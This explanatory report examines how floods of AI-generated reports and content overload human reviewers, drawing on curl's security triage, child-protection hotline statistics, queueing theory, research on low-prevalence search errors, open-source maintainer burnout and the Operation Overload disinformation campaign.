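# How mass AI-generated material overloads human review

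## What is triage, and how can volume alone defeat it?

Triage is the first reading of incoming items, when someone decides what to investigate, in what order, and what to drop. Child-protection hotlines, software projects, scientific journals and social media companies depend on it, and they usually have only a few trained people to do it. With generative AI, almost anyone can easily produce the reports, papers, posts and images that these people read, but checking one item still takes a person minutes, hours or sometimes days.

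One such inbox belongs to curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. In May 2026 its seven-person security team was receiving more than one report a day of a suspected vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure* (2026). That was double the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. The reports were long and detailed, and working through them filled almost all of his days.

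The intake is the channel through which items reach reviewers. At curl, it is a private form on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and, for less serious flaws, the project's public issue tracker. Under curl's disclosure policy, someone on the team first replies to confirm that a human has seen the report. The team then triages it, as Stenberg described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Several team members analyse the claim, question the reporter and run any code included in the report. They close most reports quickly. Some reports describe ordinary bugs with no security consequences, which the team moves to the public tracker. A small fraction are real vulnerabilities, which the team grades from low to critical. Assessment alone takes anywhere from hours to several days.

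Review capacity is the number of items that the available people can properly assess in a given time. Stenberg, who works on curl full time, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four team members for between half an hour and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of labour in total. His colleagues might have three hours a week for curl, so a single difficult report can use up all the time a colleague has for it that week.

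The valid rate is the share of incoming items that turn out to be what reviewers are looking for. About 5 percent of the reports that curl received in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities. Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a conference talk by Stenberg, that the rate had once been nearer one in six. The drop meant that the team had to read about twenty reports to find each real flaw, up from about six. Only about two reports a week arrived during those six months, but the team already found the work exhausting.

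A low rate of valid reports makes overload worse, but volume alone can cause it. By spring 2026, reports made up by AI had almost disappeared from curl's inbox, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). Yet that October, curl received about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days after it, and he spent most of the week sorting them, according to his newsletter of October 24, 2026. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items per period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Once V × L exceeds C, some items go unread or reviewers read each one less carefully. The inequality has no term for quality, so enough accurate reports will exceed the limit too.

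### Cheap to produce, slow to check

Before language models, the work of producing a submission limited how many reviewers received. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* gives the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted its story guidelines into an AI and sent in the result. Effort used to limit security reports too, because someone had to look for a flaw for days before sending a report that a maintainer (one of the people who run a software project) would take an afternoon to assess.

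That rough balance has gone. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites a cost of $2.33 and about 19 minutes to generate a research paper with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while volunteers spend thousands of hours reviewing. In software, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a report might take a maintainer two to eight unplanned hours. He told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). At two to eight hours each, a hundred reports would take five to twenty working weeks.

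The most lopsided figure comes from Contrast Security, a security software vendor, and Stenberg quoted it in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on a first look at each, the reviews would cost $128,000, about four hundred times the price of the scan, not including any fixes. The half hour is an assumption, and the vendor has a commercial interest in a high figure, but curl's experience suggests that half an hour is somewhat low.

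Checking stays slow partly because reviewers can no longer judge much from a report's polish. In May 2025 curl received a report of an exploit in its handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, with demonstration code and debugger output. The function it named did not exist, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on it. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) argues that reviewers can rely less on surface cues as models improve, and will have to reproduce the claimed attack instead.

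Accurate reports can take even longer, since someone has to understand the flaw, judge its severity, write a patch and draft a public advisory. They also tend to be hundreds of lines long. AI has made one part of the job easier, because reports now often include working code that triggers the problem, which reporters once found hard to write.

### How far the denial-of-service comparison goes

In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a computer so many requests that it can no longer serve its legitimate users. If the requests come from many machines at once, the attack is "distributed", or a DDoS. "We are effectively being DDoSed," Stenberg wrote in 2025, in a post that OSnews reproduced. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to academics who upload machine-written literature reviews. The comparison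 is fair up to a point. In both cases, sending something takes almost no effort but uses up a scarce resource at the receiving end, and blocking one sender achieves little when anybody can open a new account the next day.

Unlike servers, which usually work as well after an attack as before it, reviewers tire, and some of them leave. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects blog posts, Reddit threads and emails between mentors in open-source projects. In these accounts, people wear out first, and then projects start closing their doors. One mentor wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout.

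Review teams can also change how they handle reports. When the reports kept coming in October 2026, curl's team decided to handle all low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could share the work, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). In December, the team postponed a batch of 25 findings until after its next release, according to his December 5 newsletter.

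This kind of flood also doesn't have to look like a spike in traffic. Across 294 widely used projects, Afroz and colleagues estimated that proposed code changes in 2025 were only 6.8 percent above the level predicted from the previous two years, a rise that a server's operator would hardly notice. The share that maintainers accepted from one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than predicted. The method has no comparison group, so the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, and the number of bug reports and other issues fell. But if the figures are roughly right, maintainers were struggling with a modest rise in volume and a marked decline in the quality of what newcomers sent them.

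### What arrives, and why people send it

People who talk loosely of a flood of "AI content" group very different things together. The CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of online child exploitation, received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI. The *2025 CyberTipline Report*, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the service, attributes more than 1.1 million of them to Amazon, which had been scanning its AI training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Those reports gave police no information about an offender or victim that they could act on. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material; the scans had matched known images of real victims. About 182,000 other reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried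 to make AI-generated CSAM.

It helps to keep these apart:

- Fabricated material, where a machine made the content itself: an AI-generated image of child abuse.
- False or empty reports that a machine wrote or triggered: the report on curl's nonexistent HTTP/3 function, or an Amazon tip with nothing in it to investigate.
- Accurate findings that arrive faster than people can act on them: the 41 real flaws and bugs among 45 findings that curl received in one email in November 2026 from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic.

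Invalid volume consists of false or empty reports, which take time to dismiss and yield nothing. Valid volume consists of accurate findings, but more of them than people can handle. Fabricated material can be either, depending on who receives it. Reports of AI-generated abuse imagery are valid at a hotline, whose staff want to receive them, while a generated story is invalid at a magazine looking for human writers.

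The Anthropic email shows that the share of valid reports depends on what an intake is for. Of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, the team confirmed five, Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it warned about. So 11 percent were valid as vulnerability reports, but 91 percent were valid as bug reports. The higher share was the trouble, because it left the team with 41 real problems to deal with, and eleven were still waiting two weeks later.

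Senders also differ in motive. In a deliberate flood, a hostile sender wants to exhaust the reviewers or hide something among the rest, as a fraud ring might by burying complaints against it under thousands of invented ones. Self-interested senders want money or a better career. Until January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders $500 to $10,000 for finding flaws. Stenberg believed that the bounty was why reporters labelled everything critical. Other people send code to well-known projects to pad their résumés.

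Over-cautious senders would rather report too much than too little. Some US child-abuse investigators suspect that Meta's automated tools flag too freely because a 2024 law widened what platforms must report, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*. Amazon described its approach to scanning training data as "deliberately cautious" in a statement that MediaPost quoted.

Strictly, "attack" fits only the hostile case. Other submissions may waste just as much of a reviewer's time, and Seth Larson, who triages security reports for open-source projects, has argued for treating low-quality AI-written reports as if they were malicious, according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*. That seems a reasonable rule for how much patience to give a stranger, but it is less helpful in choosing a remedy, because ending a cash reward will not stop a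 saboteur or reassure a company that fears a fine. Some senders fit none of these descriptions. Stenberg thought many of the people sending him nonsense sincerely believed they were helping, and curl had asked Anthropic for its scan.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A reviewer or an automatic filter can pass on something worthless or throw away something genuine. A false positive is an item that a person or machine has flagged as something it is not. Sensitivity is the share of genuine cases that the reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of worthless items that the reviewer correctly rejects. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive, that 5 percent are genuine, and that an imaginary reviewer scores 90 percent on both measures:

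| | Passed on | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 genuine reports | 45 caught | 5 missed |
| 950 worthless reports | 95 false positives | 855 correctly rejected |

This reviewer gets nine decisions in ten right, yet two-thirds of the reports they pass on are worthless. If one report in six were genuine, nearly two-thirds of the reports they passed on would be genuine.

How many false positives are worth tolerating depends on how much harm a miss does. At a child-protection hotline, a missed report can leave a child with an abuser. Of 21.3 million reports in 2025, NCMEC escalated about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. False positives there also do harm by taking investigators' time with bogus leads (The Washington Times, 2026).

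When a software security team misses a valid report, the flaw stays open to whoever finds it next. As of May 2026, curl's team had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, so most single misses there would do limited harm. At a fraud-reporting service, an unread complaint could have let a bank stop a payment in time.

In scientific peer review, researchers vet each other's papers before publication, and the damage from a flaw they miss can spread widely. Naito recalls a 2020 paper based on data that nobody could verify, which led the World Health Organization to suspend its testing of the drug hydroxychloroquine in a large trial before the paper was retracted. On platforms, the public sees whatever moderators fail to catch. Meta ran more than 300 ads in 2026 containing suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to research by the non-profit Tech Transparency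 Project (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says*). The ads reached more than 29,000 people.

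## What does extra volume do to a queue and to the people who read it?

When more items arrive, every item waits longer, and the wait grows much faster than the volume. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Its simplest model uses two numbers: λ, the average number of items that arrive per day, and μ, the average number a reviewer can process per day. The ratio λ/μ is the utilisation, the share of the working day that the reviewer is busy.

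The model assumes a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival and never stops while something is waiting. Items arrive independently, at a steady average rate. Most are quick to review, but a few take a long time. The line can grow to any length, and nothing drops out of it.

As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average length of the line depends only on the utilisation, ρ. There are ρ/(1 − ρ) items in the system on average, counting the one under review. Little's law, which holds for almost any stable queue, equates that number with the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives the time from arrival to decision:

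average time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

Suppose that a reviewer can clear 40 items in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes on average.

| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Average items in the system | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 3 | 0.1 day (48 minutes) |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 0.25 day (2 hours) |
| 38 | 95% | 19 | 0.5 day (4 hours) |
| 39.5 | 98.75% | 79 | 2 days |

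Between the first row and the last, arrivals rise by less than a third, but the wait becomes twenty times as long. The reviewer has enough capacity on average in every row, but can't use the spare time from a quiet hour in a later busy one. At 75 percent utilisation, the reviewer has enough slack to work off a burst by the end of the morning, while at nearly 99 percent there is almost no slack, so each burst arrives before the last one has been cleared.

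Real queues are often worse than the model predicts. Reports tend to arrive in bunches. One blog post that Afroz and colleagues collected described seven arriving within 16 hours. Having several reviewers share the queue shortens it somewhat, but the wait still rises steeply as they near full capacity.

Once arrivals exceed capacity, the line keeps growing. At 45 arrivals a day, a reviewer who can handle 40 falls five items further behind every day. After 60 working days there are 300 items in the line, and a new one waits 300/40 = 7.5 working days before anyone opens it. Suppose 30 of the 45 daily items are the usual intake and the other 15 are machine-written junk. The number of genuine cases hasn't changed, but because they wait in the same line as the junk, someone with a genuine case now waits a week and a half for a decision that used to take under an hour. Moving urgent items to the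 front would shorten their wait but lengthen it for the rest.

The backlog also remains after the flood stops. If arrivals drop back to 30 a day, the reviewer can work through ten backlogged items a day and needs another 30 working days to clear all 300. If arrivals drop only to 38, it takes 150 working days.

Hiring raises review capacity, μ, but may not keep up with the load. Naito proves that if the load on reviewers grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. If the load grows 30 percent a year, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years. At curl, where the rate of security reports doubled between 2025 and 2026, adding a second team of the same size would delay it by one year. The proof depends on growth continuing to compound, so hiring can still work if the load levels off.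 Naito also describes the constraint behind the proof as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

### What a genuine finding costs, and what haste saves

As the valid rate falls, reviewers spend more time for each genuine finding, even when the queue is short. If every item takes the same time to check, the time spent per genuine finding is the time per item divided by the valid rate. At one hour per item, reviewers spend 6.7 hours per genuine finding when the valid rate is 15 percent, and 20 hours when it is 5 percent. curl's valid rate fell by about this much.

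Reviewers can often dismiss a worthless report faster than they can confirm a genuine one. If a genuine report takes four hours to review and a worthless one takes half an hour, the total review time per genuine report depends on the share that are valid. When 15 percent are valid, there are 5.7 worthless reports for each genuine one, and the total is 6.8 hours. When 5 percent are valid, there are 19, and the total is 13.5 hours. Quick dismissals limit the added work, but they depend on reviewers spotting junk quickly, which is harder when a fake report includes plausible code and debugger output.

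The obvious response to a growing queue is to read faster. The reviewer who receives 45 items a day would need the capacity to read 55 to bring the wait back down to 0.1 day. That leaves under nine minutes for each item, down from 12. The backlog would go away without any hiring, so a manager looking only at waiting times would see a complete success.

Reviewers who rush miss more genuine cases. In an invented example, 45 items arrive each day for 60 days, and 5 percent of the 2,700 items, or 135, are genuine. If haste lowers the reviewer's sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent, the number of missed cases doubles, from about 14 to 27. Patent offices provide some evidence that haste reduces accuracy. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

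Managers can easily underestimate how many cases reviewers miss, because missed cases, unlike a backlog, usually go unseen. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect. When reviewers get less thorough, undetected errors go up and detected ones may go down, so managers can see fewer errors even as the work gets worse.

### Reviewers miss more when genuine cases are rare

People get worse at finding things that seldom appear, even with no time limit. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of items that contain the target, which for a reviewer is roughly the valid rate.

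In the experiment that drew attention to the effect, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. (Wolfe's later account, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the rare condition at one in fifty, with 2,000 images.) They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. In signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise, this is called a criterion shift, meaning that the volunteers needed more evidence before they reported a tool.

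People also give up sooner when targets are rare. They look directly at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" faster, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes missed rare targets mainly to inattention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of images.

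But perhaps the volunteers saw the tools and pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Their 20 participants searched for tools among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and ten of them could press Escape to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
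|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the Escape key available, participants still made the same mistakes at first, but they caught most of their misses of the rarest tools a moment later. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had been answering by reflex after hundreds of images with no tool. They doubted that radiologists would do the same, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and the participants had averaged less than three seconds per image. The sample was small, with only 20 tools per person in the rare condition, and Wolfe's group had found that misses stayed fairly high even when it penalised people for answering too fast. Still, the study gives serious reason to doubt that the 30 percent figure applies to people who read slowly.

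### Do professionals do the same?

Six years later, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) answered part of that objection with a test in a working clinic, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal screening work of an urban hospital. They added the cases slowly, so the share of cancers in the daily work rose only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case while reading it. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing that it was an experiment.

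The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven can't have been too faint to see. The false positive rate was somewhat lower in the clinic, at 20 percent compared with 27 percent in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

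The comparison doesn't isolate prevalence, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each planted case, and the researchers had to pool the readings of all 14 radiologists as if they came from one observer. They argue that other differences should have favoured the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but tired radiologists fitting mammograms into a working day might also miss more than radiologists who have set aside an afternoon.

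Some experiments have found no effect from prevalence, the share of cases with disease. Fleck and Mitroff cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not significantly affect how accurately readers detected disease. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence. Both results could hold if readers still distinguish sick patients from healthy ones equally well but need stronger evidence to report disease when it is rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

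Findings in other lines of work are mostly the opposite. Wolfe's later account lists newly trained airport screeners and the laboratory specialists who read cervical smears as examples. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, trainees and novices alike missed 29 percent of targets when half of the comparisons contained one, and 13 percent when targets were more common. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found that security professionals, despite their experience, failed to detect fake IDs when the fakes were rare.

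The largest data set comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item in simulated luggage. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have little at stake, so these percentages are a poor guide to how professionals perform. The pattern is more interesting, because detection varied with the rarity of each kind of item. A reviewer might see plenty of genuine cases overall and still overlook a type that turns up once a year.

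### From X-rays to reports

Nearly all of these experiments used pictures. People who triage vulnerability reports or fraud complaints read text, ask questions and sometimes run code, and no equivalent test shows how rarity affects that work. In the closest study, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails to handle, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. Each person in the 1 percent condition saw only three attacks, so individual scores can't have been very precise.

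Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox". As an automatic filter gets better at removing attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people get worse at noticing them. A large volume of junk similarly makes genuine items a smaller share of the queue, although their number stays the same.

Network security is a natural place to look for the low-prevalence effect. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), often more than 95 percent of the alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious network activity, are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared people whose simulated alerts were 50 percent false with people whose alerts were 86 percent false. An earlier paper from the same group, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues,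 2019), reported that participants tended to err toward caution by treating false alarms as real. The security industry similarly prefers to catch attacks even if that means many false positives. The paper's conclusion adds, partly from personal experience, that analysts may grow comfortable with false alarms, which teach them what normal traffic looks like. The low-prevalence effect therefore isn't inevitable, since training and a clear sense of which mistake is worse may lead people to err toward caution instead.

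A typical flood of AI-generated reports might lower the share that are valid from 15 to 5 percent. If the laboratory results carry over, a reviewer would then miss about 24 percent of the valid reports, up from about 17 percent, by interpolation from Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected figures. At one hour per report, the reviewer would spend about 26 hours for each valid report caught, up from 8. This is a rough extrapolation from a three-second task, but it suggests that at these rates the extra reading is a bigger problem than the extra misses. If only one report in a few hundred were valid, misses could become the bigger problem.

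A flood of mostly accurate reports should have the opposite effect, making reviewers too quick to say yes. Wolfe's group found more false alarms and fewer misses at very high prevalence. Most of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl were real, but following the advice in one of them would have created a vulnerability. A reviewer who had just confirmed a dozen findings in a row might well have accepted that one too.

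### Would a second reader help?

A second opinion, the usual remedy for human error, works only if the readers make different mistakes. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who had sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. The researchers then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority verdict, which reduced errors at moderate prevalence but increased the misses at 10 percent.

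If each of three people is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which exceeds p only when p is above one half. When p is below one half, the majority is wrong more often than one person is, and a larger group is wrong even more often.

Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection of rare targets was mixing in bursts of images where targets were common, with feedback after each answer. It also raised false alarms.

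Epping and colleagues tested a version of that idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images that the 290 participants saw were test images with known answers, on which they got immediate feedback. Of the other images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. Of the test images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells for some participants and half did for others. Participants who saw more cancerous cells in the test images missed fewer in the other images but raised more false alarms.

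The largest improvement came from asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no. When 20 percent of the test images were cancerous, groups of nine yes-or-no voters missed 28 percent of cancerous cells. With probabilities, the researchers could use the test images to measure how much each person, and then the group, underestimated the chance of cancer. Correcting for this reduced misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms at only about 3 percent.

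A hotline or a security team could do something similar by planting old, resolved cases in the queue, but reviewing them takes time. If a third of the items are tests, a reviewer who clears 40 a day gets through only 27 real ones. A team that is already overloaded would gain accuracy but fall further behind, though a smaller share of test cases might still help.

### From overwork to closed channels

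The queue model treats arrivals and capacity as given. But in an open-source project, exhausted reviewers can slow down or leave, and a team can decide to stop accepting submissions. Afroz and colleagues examined both responses in a July 2026 study. They began with 12 blog posts, 24 threads from Reddit's open-source forum and 13 threads from a mailing list for mentors, and sorted the relevant passages into six themes.

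| Theme | Passages |
|---|---|
| More submissions than reviewers can handle | 77 |
| Submissions that look plausible but are poor | 35 |
| Communities closing channels and restricting newcomers | 33 |
| One-off contributors who never engage again | 22 |
| Rewards and platform features that encourage mass submission | 19 |
| Exhaustion and withdrawal among maintainers and mentors | 19 |

The researchers found the blog posts and Reddit threads by searching for phrases such as "AI-generated pull requests" (a pull request is a proposed code change), so the collection favours people with a complaint. They used the collection to describe the problem and checked project records to see whether it was widespread.

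The records cover January 2023 to December 2025 and include 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues (bug reports and requests from users). In 2025, the 294 projects together had about 520 more pull requests a week than the researchers' statistical model predicted. That is about 27,000 over the year, but fewer than two a week for the average project. The increase varied widely between projects. At Kibana, a data-visualisation tool, weekly pull requests rose by half, from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

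Drive-by contributors, who submitted only once, accounted for about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and repeat contributors sent nearly all the rest. The 18 percent shortfall in acceptances applied only to one-time contributors; for repeat contributors it was about 3 percent. A project that shut out newcomers would get rid of many poor submissions but still have most of the extra volume.

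As a check, the researchers tested the model as if the change had come a year earlier, in January 2024. As expected, they found no significant shift in pull requests, but they did find one in issues. Because issues were already changing before 2025, the results for them are weaker evidence about AI. The researchers also had no data on who used AI.

Afroz and colleagues describe maintainers becoming exhausted before projects began imposing restrictions. Maintainers described searching through nonsense for a few pull requests from real newcomers, and one blogger complained that rejecting submissions took longer than writing the code. One mentor's project "had to stop assigning issues at all", and another project blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

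That order makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. The study gives a date for each theme in each source. If these dates mark when a theme first came up, restrictions came up before exhaustion both in the mentors' emails (April 2025 versus March 2026) and on Reddit (five months earlier). Some projects may have imposed restrictions to avoid burnout. Or people may mention a new rule as soon as they make it but admit to exhaustion much later.

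The researchers then interviewed 11 maintainers about possible responses and asked 229 open-source practitioners which ones they would adopt. The most popular were tighter automatic tests (73 percent) and closing suspicious submissions without review (71 percent). Only 34 percent were likely to expand triage by rotating the job or inviting the community to help, the only option that would directly add human reviewers. One reason is that it requires people with time and expertise, whom an overloaded project lacks.

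Afroz and colleagues call the likely outcome a rigidity trap. Maintainers start out as newcomers, so a project that turns newcomers away lowers its arrival rate (λ) now and its review rate (μ) some years later. They don't test this prediction, and three years of data would be too short to test it. The worry is still reasonable, especially for projects that already depend on a few people.

### Burnout and disturbing material

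Burnout can sharply lengthen waits in a busy queue because there is so little spare capacity. For the reviewer who receives 38 items a day and can clear 40, a 3 percent drop in capacity from fatigue, to 38.8, raises the average wait from half a day to a day and a quarter. A 5 percent drop leaves no spare capacity, and the backlog starts to grow without limit. If seven people share the capacity of 40 and one quits, the other six can clear about 34 items a day, and the backlog grows by nearly four a day.

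The evidence on burnout from AI submissions is mostly testimony. Afroz and colleagues didn't measure stress, hours or resignations, and their 19 passages on exhaustion come from people who chose to write about it. The passages suggest that workload is only part of the problem. One mentor had enjoyed reviewing beginners' code, even with its mistakes, because it showed a real effort to learn, but wrote that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". Another used to see from the code what had confused a contributor, and asked whether mentors were now supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini, two AI models. Volunteers aren't paid, so losing the part of the work they enjoy may be as good a reason to leave as the extra hours.

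For reviewers at child-protection hotlines and on social media, the material itself can be harmful. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that viewing violent and abusive content had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't establish how common such harm is or how it varies with volume. But a reviewer has to look at an image of abuse before deciding whether it is new, old or machine-made, so more of these images means more exposure, even if none of them leads to an investigation. Employers can limit each reviewer's hours on this work, but that also reduces capacity. If a hotline cut viewing time by a quarter, a reviewer who used to clear 40 items a day would clear 30.

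## Has anyone flooded reviewers on purpose?

People have flooded reviewers on purpose, but most of the clear cases did not need AI. The best-documented campaign that did use AI was a pro-Russian operation aimed at fact-checkers, and its goal seems to have been publicity at least as much as wasting their time.

### Telling an attack from a crowd

In May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to send the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Enough viewers did so at once to overload the agency's badly designed website for public comments. The FCC said that month that a denial-of-service attack had disrupted the site, but its inspector general concluded the following year that there had been no attack.

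Reviewers can't infer motive from volume alone. Signs of coordination are slightly better evidence, such as dozens of supposedly unrelated people sending the same text, or their accounts all going quiet on the same days. But coordinated messages can also be sincere, as in letter-writing campaigns organised by unions and charities.

A better clue to intent is whether the sender cares if the item is accepted. Someone who wants a bug bounty needs the report to be accepted, so they have a reason to answer questions and fix mistakes. A saboteur gains as much from a report that the team rejects after four hours of work as from one that it accepts. But many careless people also send something once and never reply, so silence alone doesn't prove sabotage.

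Timing can be stronger evidence that a flood is deliberate. Fraudsters sometimes hide a bank's warning to a customer among thousands of unwanted newsletters while they move the money. If a fraud service received a surge of invented complaints that began just before a large theft and stopped just after it, few people would think it was a coincidence.

The strongest evidence is the sender's own words, in a public appeal, a private message or a leaked plan.

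### Operation Overload

In January 2024 the news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists, exposed a network of accounts on X that kept asking Western journalists to verify fabricated stories about Ukraine. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a non-profit that tracks disinformation, then found that fact-checkers were also getting emails about the same fakes. They named the campaign Operation Overload. For the report *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) collected 221 of the emails from 20 organisations. The oldest email was from August 2023. On X, the campaign had targeted more than 800 fact-checkers, newsrooms and research groups.

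The emails came from people posing as concerned citizens and asking whether a story was true. Many of the stories were videos with the logo of a well-known broadcaster. One, supposedly from Al Jazeera, was about a Ukrainian refugee who set fire to a DNA testing centre because his results showed he was only 8 percent Ukrainian. The organisers usually posted a story in several places before they asked anyone to check it, so that it seemed to be spreading by itself.

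Those 221 emails were a tiny sample. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), an update that September, put the total since January at about 71,000, sent to nearly 250 organisations, or an average of seven or eight a week each. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, first published by WIRED, reports that the campaign sent up to 170,000 more to over 240 recipients from September 2024 to the following spring. The average recipient could have been getting nearly 20 a week in that period.

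Gilbert reports that researchers counted 230 distinct pieces of content in the campaign's first year and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, most of them made with AI tools. The monthly rate rose from about 19 to 73. The organisers seem to have used ordinary, free image and voice generators. For one video, they took footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about a science prize, and cloned her voice so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for a far-right party. The text of the emails was not AI-generated.

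This division of labour affects reviewers' time because a fact-checker who recognises an email can delete a hundred copies in seconds, while each new video may need its own investigation. The campaign used AI to make more distinct fakes, which added to the slower work. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a study of several influence campaigns including this one, found that AI had made them faster and larger, but their content stayed poor.

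### Was fact-checkers' time the target?

Few researchers doubt that the campaign was organised. Different newsrooms received identical emails, which arrived on weekdays and paused for Western public holidays. CheckFirst traced some of them to a residential internet address in Russia. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 countries monitor foreign interference, calls the operation "Russian state-aligned". *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) cites earlier research that tentatively ties it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, which run influence campaigns for the Russian presidential administration. The evidence for that link is similar tactics, shared distribution networks and a Telegram channel listed in a leaked presentation.

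The organisers' aim is less certain. Atanasova and colleagues say the main aim was to overwhelm fact-checkers and make them work extra hours. The best argument for this is that the organisers went out of their way to contact fact-checkers. A propagandist who only wanted to fool the public would normally avoid the people most likely to expose the fake.

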